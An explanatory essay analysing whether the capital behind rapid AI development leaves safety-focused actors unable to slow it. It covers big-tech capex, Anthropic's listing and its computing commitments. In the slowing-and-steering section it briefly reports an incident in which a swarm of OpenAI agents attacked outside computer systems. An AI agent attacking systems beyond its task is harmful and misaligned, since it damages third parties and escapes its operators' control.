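# Capital behind rapid AI development, the gap between lab valuations and big technology firms' market value, and the power to slow AI

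## The argument from capital and the quantities it compares

Building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) takes chips, buildings and electricity on a very large scale, and a few companies pay for most of them. Some people at those companies, and some donors, campaigners and officials, think progress is dangerously fast and would accept a slower pace to reduce the risk. The argument from capital is that these people cannot slow progress down, because they control far less money than others have put into rapid development.

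Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta, the four largest spenders on AI data centres, at $720–740 billion. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, went public in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Microsoft was worth more than twice as much, at $3.8 trillion, and Apple nearly three times as much, at $5.1 trillion. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over worries about AI safety. Anthropic now has nearly $900 billion of computing commitments, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

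In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Far more capital stands behind rapid AI development than safety-focused actors command.
2. The labs that train the leading models, including the safety-focused ones, are small beside the large technology firms.
3. Whoever commands the most capital sets the pace.
4. What one actor withdraws, others replace.

Therefore safety-focused actors cannot slow AI development. At most they can steer it.

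The comparison of sums matters only if money decides the pace of AI development, and on its own that premise is too strong. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that governments do not let private companies enrich uranium without oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. It also lists new drugs, housing construction and hairdressing among the things that American authorities regulate. The richest company in any of these fields cannot simply go as fast as it likes. A defender of the argument has to add that the money behind AI is large enough, or brings enough political influence, to prevent such rules.

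The argument relies on the claim that labs are small to rule out a safety-focused lab that could outspend all its rivals, because such a lab might set the pace of AI development by itself.

Replacement happens when one actor stops while others carry on. If every leading lab slowed at once, none of them would take up what the others gave up, although other labs still might. Replacement is therefore a reason to think that nobody can slow AI alone. The claim that safety-focused actors cannot slow it at all also requires evidence that they cannot get the others to join.

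### Who has made the argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has come closest to making this argument. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he put the money to be made from AI at "literally trillions of dollars per year" and called the technology "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to impose any restraint on it. He had already stated the argument's conclusion in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an earlier essay on understanding the inner workings of AI models, where he wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He also gave a reason that doesn't depend on money. He expected that if the United States and China reached powerful AI together, their rivalry would rule out any slowdown.

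The investor mhdempsey makes a version of this argument in *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, writing that "Markets always win on a long enough time horizon." In this account, researchers who might refuse to work are the last real check on the labs, and that check weakens as AI takes over more of their work and as stock-market listings bring in shareholders who want growth. The main example is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter backing Anthropic's limits, but the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk anyway, and OpenAI got the contract. Mhdempsey no longer expects goodwill to slow the labs, but still proposes to steer them by making safety profitable through product certification, service contracts and liability.

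Its pessimism about staff now looks a little premature. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories still accepted the replacement premise, writing that no single lab could ease off under "intense competitive pressure". Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each does worse by cooperating alone.

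Anthropic had already acted on the same reasoning. It dropped a pledge to stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold unless it could be sure the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". An older blog essay, *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would work best on those capable of shame, which it took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and would hand the lead to companies that cared less. If that is right, the work that replaced a careful lab's would be worse than the work the lab had withdrawn.

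Some participants in online debates about AI safety draw the opposite lesson from the imbalance: they see the small size of safety funding as a reason to add to it. If investment in AI is roughly $600 billion a year and safety work receives $200 million, another $200 million would double the safety effort, while taking the same amount from AI investment would shrink it by about 0.03%. The arithmetic is correct, but a doubled budget helps only if there is useful work to fund. The argument has little appeal for people who want a ban because they think the technical problem is too hard to solve in time. It also does not contradict the argument from capital, since safety research changes how companies build models without necessarily delaying them.

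AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* replies more directly by objecting to a double standard. People in AI safety put enormous effort into very difficult technical problems, but treat the difficulty of slowing AI as a reason not to try. Nobody has shown that slowing AI is much harder than the technical work. This does not make a slowdown likely, but anyone who concludes that it is impossible because it is very hard has to justify that step.

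### What the sums measure

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from comparing different kinds of dollar amounts, such as a company's valuation and the cash it has to spend. For example, an invented company called Alder creates 10 million new shares and sells them at $100 each, raising $1 billion. After the sale there are 1,000 million shares, so the buyers own 1% of the company. At that share price Alder is valued at $100 billion, though it has only the $1 billion from the sale to spend.

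| Quantity | Definition | Alder's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | The value of a whole company implied by the price investors paid for a small part of it | $100 billion |
| Market value | The share price of a listed company times its number of shares | $120 billion, if Alder lists and its shares trade at $120 |
| Fully diluted value | Value counting the shares that would exist if options, stock awards and convertible securities became shares | $110 billion at $100 a share, if staff hold awards over another 100 million shares |
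| Capital expenditure (capex) | Money a firm spends in a period on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment | $400 million a year |
| Commitment | A contract or announced plan to spend in future, which may or may not be cancellable | $3 billion for computing over five years |
| Backlog | Contracted sales that a supplier has not yet delivered | The same $3 billion, seen from the supplier's side |
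| Run rate | Recent revenue scaled up to a year | $600 million, after one month with $50 million of sales |
| Free cash flow | Cash from operations minus capex | Minus $300 million a year, if operations bring in $100 million |

Valuation, market value and cash in the bank are stocks, which are amounts that exist at one moment. Capex, revenue and free cash flow are flows, which are amounts per month or per year. A commitment is a stock of promised payments that becomes a flow as the bills arrive.

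Alder cannot spend its valuation. Of the $100 billion, $1 billion is the cash it has just received, and the other $99 billion is what investors think the rest of the company is worth. To turn more of that into cash, Alder must borrow against its prospects or sell more shares, which gives new owners part of the company and may lower the share price. Alder receives nothing when an early backer sells existing shares to someone else.

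Anthropic's listing followed the same pattern on a larger scale. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company raised $81.3 billion. The share price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting employee options and restricted shares, so it sold a little over 5% of itself. A private sale of shares worth $26 billion brought the total above $107 billion, which covers about an eighth of the company's computing commitments. The rest has to come from revenue, later share sales or debt, which Amodei has said he hopes to use at some point.

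The buyers in the private sale included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Google also supplies Anthropic with compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. This makes it hard to add up "the money behind AI" without double counting, because Google's investment, Anthropic's payments to Google and Google's spending on the data centres that serve Anthropic may partly be the same dollars.

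A common shortcut is to divide a year's capex by a valuation, but the result is not a share of anything. Dividing the midpoint of the four firms' plans, $730 billion, by Anthropic's $1.75 trillion gives 42%. Using the third quarter's capex instead, a little over $210 billion by Fitzgerald's count, gives 12%, although only the length of the period has changed. Using the $2 trillion at which Anthropic briefly traded on its first morning lowers the yearly figure by about five percentage points, although the firms' spending plans are the same.

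A valid comparison sets a flow against another flow over the same period, or a stock against another stock on the same date. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion would have paid for about 8% of the four firms' capex in that quarter. The lab therefore could not match their building programme out of its sales, but this comparison doesn't show how much it could raise or rent.

### Who counts as what

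A frontier lab trains models at or near the best available capability. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent labs, while Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet. The large technology firms in this debate are mainly the "big four" (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta) and chip suppliers such as Nvidia. Apple is worth more than any of these but is not among the four largest spenders on AI data centres, so market value is a poor guide to a firm's AI spending.

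Several companies are both AI labs and big technology firms. Alphabet and Meta train their own models and also build data centres on the largest scale. SpaceX, the rocket company, makes the Grok models and has budgeted $88.1 billion of investment for 2026 and $278 billion for 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Anthropic, valued at $1.75 trillion, is hard to call small. The premise that labs are small holds best when an independent lab is compared with the big four combined, and worst when the lab is part of one of them.

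"Safety-focused" is the hardest label to apply. Here it covers any lab, investor, funder, campaign or official that would accept slower AI progress to reduce its risks. Anthropic's founding history and Amodei's warnings support applying the label to Anthropic, but critics point to its conduct. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On the Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei in effect affirms his commitment to racing because others will go ahead regardless, and Quartz remarked that the trap Amodei describes is a gold rush he is helping to lead. OpenAI is just as hard to classify. It continued building even though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported.

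Counting Anthropic as a safety-focused actor can move hundreds of billions of dollars from one side of the first premise to the other, and such actors would then no longer be poor. But most of Anthropic's promised spending is on computing, which makes models more capable, so this money is better sorted by what it buys than by the spender's beliefs.

Personal wealth is different because its owners can direct it elsewhere. Amodei and his six co-founders hold about 10% of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price, and they have pledged 80% of their wealth to philanthropy, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. The pledge would come to almost $120 billion, but none of it is cash until they sell shares, and they have not promised it all to AI safety. If a tenth went to AI safety over twenty years, it would provide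 $600 million a year, which is three times the rough $200 million in the forum arithmetic but less than a thousandth of the big four's yearly capex.

### Slowing and steering

Slowing AI means delaying more capable models, while steering it means changing how companies build, test or use models without delaying them. Anthropic's safety policy has included commitments to do both. The pledge it dropped was a commitment to slow, since crossing a threshold could have stopped training. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes what Anthropic still promises to do whatever its rivals do. For example, when a model reaches the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic will keep filters on dangerous requests, controls on access and security around the model. These measures steer AI because they add protection without delaying the model.

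A safeguard is harder to distinguish from a slowdown when it takes time. Three months of testing before release delays public access, but it slows development only if it also delays the next training run. If the company trains a successor during those months, capability keeps advancing inside the company at the same speed.

In an earlier essay, Amodei suggested that a country with a lead of a year or two could "spend" part of it on understanding its models before going further. On that view, the power to slow AI depends on how far behind the rivals are, which money affects but does not determine. By September 2026 he was calling for a slowdown directly. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He cited AI's growing part in building its successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked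 outside computer systems, and argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan is still consistent with the replacement premise. The first step gives outside evaluators employee-like access to a lab so that they can check its safety practices. This is a form of steering, and Anthropic committed to it on its own. The second step would limit the rate of progress, which requires the other companies in democratic countries to take part and, for some forms of coordination, government support. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

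## What is spent on AI each year

The best evidence on AI spending is the capital expenditure that the big four report every quarter. Together they spent between $207 billion and $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $113 billion a year earlier.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow, same quarter | Capex planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | about $220 billion |
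| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | −$26.1 billion | $720–740 billion |

The spending plans and most of the capex figures come from Fitzgerald. The figures for Microsoft's quarter come from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). The cash flows come from a Financial Times count reported by Finance.ua.

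Nearly all of the $3 billion gap between the two totals comes from their figures for Amazon. Fitzgerald puts Amazon's spending at $78.7 billion, including finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases on credit. The Financial Times puts it at $75.8 billion. Amazon's own accounts use a third measure, which subtracts money received from equipment sales and incentives. On that basis, Amazon (2026) spent about $211 billion in the twelve months to September, $42.4 billion more than the $168.3 billion in cash its operations brought in. These differences are small beside the growth in spending, but they matter when comparing companies. TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa* points out that Meta counts repayments on its finance leases as capex, so its cash flow will look worse than that of a firm that leaves them out.

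The four companies spent roughly $150 billion in 2023. Fitzgerald notes that their spending in the latest quarter equals 84% of their 2024 total, which implies about $250 billion for that year. They spent $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). If they carry out their 2026 plans, their annual spending will have nearly tripled in two years.

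The 2026 total is still partly a forecast. The four companies had spent a little over $515 billion of it by the end of September. Alphabet has to spend $63–73 billion in the last quarter to reach its target, after a record $51.4 billion in the third. Microsoft has already lowered its figure by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. Its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply, so the cut was not a sign of caution.

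Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. According to LaC News24, Bank of America expects the "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, to spend up to $1,163 billion that year, about $163 billion more than the cash they generate.

### Spending outside the big four

Several other companies now spend on a scale that would have put them among the leaders a few years ago. A German stock-market analysis, *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), collects their plans:

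- Oracle, a database company that now rents out AI computing, plans $90–95 billion in its financial year to May 2027.
- SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, invested $48.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and expects to add $35–40 billion in the fourth quarter. The $88.1 billion usually given as its budget is the top of that range. The figure is for the whole company, which also builds rockets and satellites.
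- CoreWeave and Nebius, two "neoclouds" that specialise in renting out AI chips, plan about $38 billion and $27 billion.

Adding the midpoints to the big four's plans gives about $973 billion, which is a rough total for 2026 because five months of Oracle's fiscal year fall in 2027.

A total of capex across companies should count most machines only once, even when companies rent computing from each other, because the owner of a data centre records the capex and the tenant records rent as a running cost. Finance leases are an exception, because the same building can appear in both the builder's and the tenant's figures. For a single company, though, capex can understate the computing it controls. Alphabet's finance chief expects the cost of third-party cloud capacity to reduce profit margins, as CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports, and Alphabet's $51.4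 billion in capex includes none of that rent.

Chinese spending is harder to measure. The research firm TrendForce forecasts 2026 capex of $957 billion for nine cloud companies, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Five are American (the big four and Oracle) and four are Chinese (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). Subtracting the American companies' own spending plans leaves about $135 billion for the Chinese four. TrendForce may have used different numbers for the American companies, so this estimate could be off by tens of billions. The $135 billion also excludes Chinese state funds and smaller Chinese firms.

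Most money from venture capital and Gulf state funds should be left out of this total, because it goes to companies that buy or rent computing. Adding it to capex would count many of the same dollars twice, as with Google's investment in Anthropic. Only the part that labs spend on other things, such as salaries, adds to the total. One of the Gulf funds is MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund that OpenAI named in January 2025 as one of the first backers of its Stargate data-centre venture.

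### How much of the capex is for AI

St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026), in *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, put the 2026 capital expenditure of the big four technology firms and Oracle above $700 billion, with about 75% of it going to AI infrastructure, the share that appears most often. They work at Microsoft, but they took the estimate from another publication as background for a paper on scheduling requests to AI models, and did not measure it themselves.

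The companies' own statements are consistent with this but do not establish AI's share of the spending. Amazon's capital spending in the year to September rose by $94.8 billion, which the company says "primarily reflects investments in artificial intelligence". The increase is 45% of the year's spending, and the statement does not cover the rest. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says the $220 billion for 2026 is largely for AI data centres, but it also pays for robots, semiconductors and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud division, accounted for $51.1 billion of the third quarter's $78.7 billion, or 65%, although Fitzgerald gives 73%. Some of the AWS spending is for ordinary cloud work, such as storing files and running websites.

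A crude check on the 75% is to assume that the big four's ordinary spending stayed at its 2023 level of roughly $150 billion and that everything above it was for AI. AI would then account for about 79% of the 2026 plans, or 66% with 2024 as the baseline. The method overstates AI's share because ordinary cloud business would have grown anyway, but it also understates it because some of the baseline spending was already for AI. Still, an estimate of two thirds to four fifths seems reasonable. At 75%, the big four would spend about $550 billion on AI in 2026.

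AI spending covers more than the development of frontier models. Meta uses AI to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and *Meta-Aktie* reports that its finance chief credits these recommendations with more user activity and better advertising revenue. Chips bought for that purpose count as AI spending but do little to advance frontier models. AI spending is also hard to separate from ordinary cloud spending at Amazon, where Jassy says that customers who buy AI services go on to use more ordinary computing, storage and networking.

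### Training new models or serving customers

Only part of the $550 billion is meant to speed up AI progress. Companies use AI chips mainly for training, which produces new models, and inference (or serving), which runs finished models to answer users' requests. Training here includes the experiments that lead up to a new model. The big four do not report how their capex is divided between training and inference, and there is little outside evidence.

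Serving is growing fast. Developers' use of Google's models reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, more than four times the level of a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, token volume grew nearly seventeenfold in a year. These numbers reflect demand, but they can't be used to work out what share of the hardware goes to serving, because the computing needed for each token also changes. Meta, for example, expects to make its Muse assistant more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which could let it serve ten times as many requests at about the same cost.

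The evidence on spending for AI development is no better. Alphabet reported a third-quarter operating loss of $7.66 billion on activities that it does not assign to any one business, and said that the loss mainly reflected AI research and development. The loss equals 15% of the quarter's $51.4 billion capex, but this ratio does not show how much of the capex went to research. Capex includes the full price of a server when Alphabet buys it, whereas operating costs include only the wear on equipment during the quarter, along with salaries and other expenses. A server that lasts six years adds about 4% of its price to costs each quarter, so a large part of the capex could go to research while very little of it appeared in that loss.

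The research firm Gartner attributes the growth in spending to serving AI models, which expanded faster than it had anticipated, and to training them, which needs ever more computing. Its figures don't separate the two either.

There may be no fixed split between spending on developing frontier models, serving them and renting out chips by the hour. St. Amant and colleagues note that all three compete for the same scarce hardware, and a company can move many of its chips from one use to another when its priorities change. This partly supports the argument from capital and partly weakens it. Capacity built for customers can later train a larger model, so spending on serving can also speed up development, and revenue from serving helps to pay for training. But a company that paused training could use the freed chips to serve customers waiting for capacity, so owning data centres does not commit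 it to training the next model.

If half of the $550 billion went to training, that would be $275 billion a year. If only a tenth did, it would be $55 billion, still 275 times the $200 million a year cited for safety work in the online debate about funding. So the claim that far more money goes to speeding up AI than to safety work does not depend on the share spent on training. But that share does affect how much of the $720–740 billion would have to stop for AI progress to slow, and nobody outside the companies can say at present how much that is.

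### How the companies pay for it

Until recently, the big four paid for nearly everything from the cash their businesses brought in. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $36.4 billion left over after capex. A year later, they were about $45 billion short. Alphabet's free cash flow first turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, after 22 years as a listed company, and Meta's did so in the third. Only Microsoft still covers its capex from operations. Over the twelve months to September 2026, the four together still had $62 billion of free cash flow, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

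All four remain profitable. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet made a $26.2 billion profit in the same quarter that its free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion. A company pays for a data centre during construction but spreads the cost over many years in its profit figures. During a building boom, cash therefore falls well before profit does. If the spending does not bring in enough revenue, profit will be affected later.

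Alphabet's third quarter shows how a rich company covers such a gap. Its operations brought in $42.3 billion, after it paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up a stock of its own AI chips to sell. It spent $51.4 billion on capex, which left a shortfall of $9.1 billion. It raised more than four times that amount, with $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from gradually selling new shares on the stock market. It ended the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and securities. If its operating cash flow stayed the same and it met its spending plan for the fourth quarter, it would fall short by $21–31 billion that quarter. It could cover a gap of that size every quarter for at least two years from its cash and securities, without borrowing.

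Even so, borrowing has grown quickly. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, in the first nine months of 2026. That equals 42% of the big four's capex over the same months, or somewhat less if Oracle's capex is included. Goldman Sachs expects the debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24.

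The credit-rating agency Moody's has compared the cash that these five companies and CoreWeave generate with their spending plans. According to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, the six companies generated $644 billion after dividends in the year to June 2026 and are expected to spend more than $800 billion in the 2026 calendar year. The two periods overlap by only six months, so the difference is not an exact funding gap. Moody's believes that most of the large companies can take on more debt. It also expects more of the risk to pass to banks and to private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies rather than buying publicly traded bonds.

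Some of the borrowing never appears in the technology company's capex. Meta has agreed to put in 20%, about $8 billion, of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, leaving others to provide roughly $33 billion. The projects build the data centres, and Meta rents them, starting in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. The arrangement is off-balance-sheet because most of the debt belongs to a separate entity, although Meta's rent pays the investors back. Meta's own accounts show only a fraction of the building cost, so reported capex probably understates what the industry is building. Leases of this sort also make up a large share of the companies' long-term commitments.

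The companies are now also turning to shareholders. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta has announced plans for $95 billion, backed by the chip suppliers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. If those suppliers invest their own money, Meta's plan will be another case of circular financing, since Meta will spend much of the proceeds on chips. Meta is also creating non-voting shares so that it can raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. The two plans total $180 billion, a quarter of what the big four plan to spend in 2026. Companies with this much cash coming in do not usually sell shares to pay for buildings, and the fall in share prices in October suggests that investors have noticed.

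### Why worldwide estimates differ

Forecasts of total AI spending in 2027 range from about $1 trillion to more than $4 trillion, mostly because forecasters count different things. S&P Global Ratings, in a study of six American companies, expects AI infrastructure investment to pass $1.3 trillion (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*). Morgan Stanley expects about $1.66 trillion from large cloud companies and specialist data-centre operators (*2 Konzerne zahlen über 40 Prozent*, 2026). Gartner's forecast covers buyers of every kind worldwide (Business Standard, *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*).

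| Forecaster | 2026 | 2027 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | over $0.8 trillion | over $1 trillion | All capex of the big four, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| S&P | – | over $1.3 trillion | AI infrastructure, in a study of the big four, Oracle and SpaceX |
| TrendForce | $0.96 trillion | over $1.5 trillion | All capex of the big four, Oracle and four Chinese firms |
| Morgan Stanley | – | $1.66 trillion | Investment by large cloud firms and specialist operators |
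| Gartner, infrastructure | $1.56 trillion | $2.4 trillion | AI infrastructure bought by anyone, worldwide |
| Gartner, all AI | $2.75 trillion | $4.05 trillion | The same, plus software, services, security and models |

The main difference between the Moody's and S&P lists is that one includes CoreWeave and the other SpaceX. SpaceX's $278 billion budget for 2027 could alone explain most of the gap between the two lists. TrendForce's list leaves out both and adds the four Chinese companies.

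The difference in scope explains only part of the gap between the two forecasts. If the Chinese companies spend about $135 billion in 2026 and grow at the 60% that TrendForce expects for the whole group, they account for a little over $200 billion of its 2027 figure. That leaves about $1.3 trillion for the five American companies, while Moody's forecasts at least $1 trillion for the same five plus CoreWeave. The forecasts are compatible, but TrendForce is clearly more bullish.

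Gartner's larger figure, $2.75 trillion, overstates the money "racing" towards more powerful AI. It includes $576 billion of AI services and $458 billion of AI software in 2026, and companies spend much of that on putting existing models to use. Its category for generative AI models comes to only $28 billion for the year. Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in a single quarter, so Gartner must either be counting most of the labs' sales under other headings or defining a model narrowly.

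Higher prices also account for some of the growth. Gartner expects spending on AI servers to rise by 81% in 2027, and attributes part of this to more expensive memory chips. TrendForce expects component costs to raise the average price of a rack of servers, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Moody's reports that memory makers have sold almost all of their AI memory for 2027 and 2028. When supply is that tight, an extra dollar buys less additional computing than before and part of it goes to suppliers' profits, so a 60% rise in spending may not buy 60% more computing.

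### Against the economy and the railways

The American economy produces roughly $32 trillion a year. The big four's planned capex for 2026 equals about 2.3% of that, and the AI part about 1.7%. Bank of America's forecast for 2027 would raise the 2.3% to around 3.5%. These percentages do not measure AI's contribution to American output, because the companies also build abroad and import much of their equipment.

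Private investors have put a larger share of a national economy into one technology before. At the peak of the British railway boom in 1847, railway building took about 7% of Britain's national income, roughly three times the big four's spending as a share of the American economy in 2026.

Much of what the railway companies bought, such as embankments, tunnels and bridges, lasted for generations, so a company could stop building in 1850 and run trains on the same line for decades. AI hardware has to be replaced much sooner. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35% went on data centres, whose parts it expects to last between seven and forty years. To keep its present capacity, Alphabet will have to replace most of that quarter's purchases by about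 2032.

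## What is promised but not yet spent

Capex measures what companies have already bought, but AI labs have also signed contracts to pay for computing for years to come. Anthropic's contracts alone now exceed what the big four plan to spend in 2026. On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

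How much such a sum matters depends on how easily the company can get out of paying it.

| Degree of commitment | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cancellable contract | The buyer owes an agreed minimum whether or not it uses the service | Anthropic's $110 billion contract with Amazon |
| Cancellable contract | The buyer pays until it gives notice | Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion |
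| Option | One side may buy or invest but has no duty to | Amazon's right to invest another $20 billion in Anthropic |
| Announced plan | A company states what it intends to spend, and nobody can hold it to that | Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre plan |

Most of the money Anthropic has promised to spend is in non-cancellable contracts. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote in a draft prospectus quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The Amazon contract has similar terms. If Anthropic needed only $90 billion of Amazon's services over the life of the contract, it would still owe the other $20 billion. Even so, a non-cancellable contract doesn't guarantee payment, because the customer may be unable to pay and the two sides can always agree to change the terms.

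### Anthropic's contracts

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document describing the company to investors before it goes public, and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Anthropic's five largest known agreements are listed below. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives the terms, and Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) gives the updated Google figure.

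| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | about $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, some already running | No, except on default |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
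| Amazon | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft does not deliver |

The SpaceX figure is the least solid, because either company could end the deal within months. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which should be in December 2026. If it gave notice at the end of March 2027, it would owe roughly $22 billion for December to June, less than a fifth of the headline sum, and nothing afterwards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that in May the deal was worth nearly $45 billion, at $1.25 billion a month, so its value nearly tripled in five months.

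The firmer contracts have grown too. Anthropic and Microsoft announced a $30 billion commitment from Anthropic in November 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's total minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, so any total goes out of date within weeks.

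Much of this computing will probably go to building new models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of it, about two thirds, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. But Anthropic runs all its computing as one shared pool, so it could use more of the new capacity to serve customers if demand grew.

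### Why the totals differ

News reports have put Anthropic's commitments at anywhere from $417 billion to more than $900 billion. The totals are dated a few weeks apart, but they differ mostly because they include different contracts.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Payments for chips and servers that Anthropic owes whatever happens to its business, under deals signed since late 2025 |
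| $475 billion | Cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda, including the cancellable SpaceX deal |
| $518 billion | Contracts with six suppliers in a September draft of the prospectus |
| Over $600 billion | Contracts with about eight suppliers, including the Broadcom leases |
| $782–807 billion | Every deal named in the October prospectus, including an estimate for Google chips due in 2028–2031 |
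| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total in November, including smaller suppliers but excluding deals without a fixed price |

The $417 billion is the closest measure of what Anthropic was obliged to spend as of October. Cancellable and planned contracts could nearly double that figure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* is wrong to report that Anthropic had signed these deals by the end of 2025. The Amazon and Google commitments both start in spring 2026, and Anthropic's purchase commitments at the end of 2025 were only about $55 billion.

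The $475 billion figure and its breakdown come from *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX contracts came to $389.9 billion in October. Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing, and Lambda, an American one, add about $86 billion. The total includes the SpaceX contract, which is among Anthropic's loosest obligations, but leaves out the Broadcom leases, even though they are among its firmest. Adding Broadcom gives $637 billion, which is probably where "over $600 billion" comes from.

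The September total of $518 billion is the sum of the contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceX and the chipmaker AMD as they stood then. CNA reported that about 80% of it was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom contracts together make up the same share of the total.

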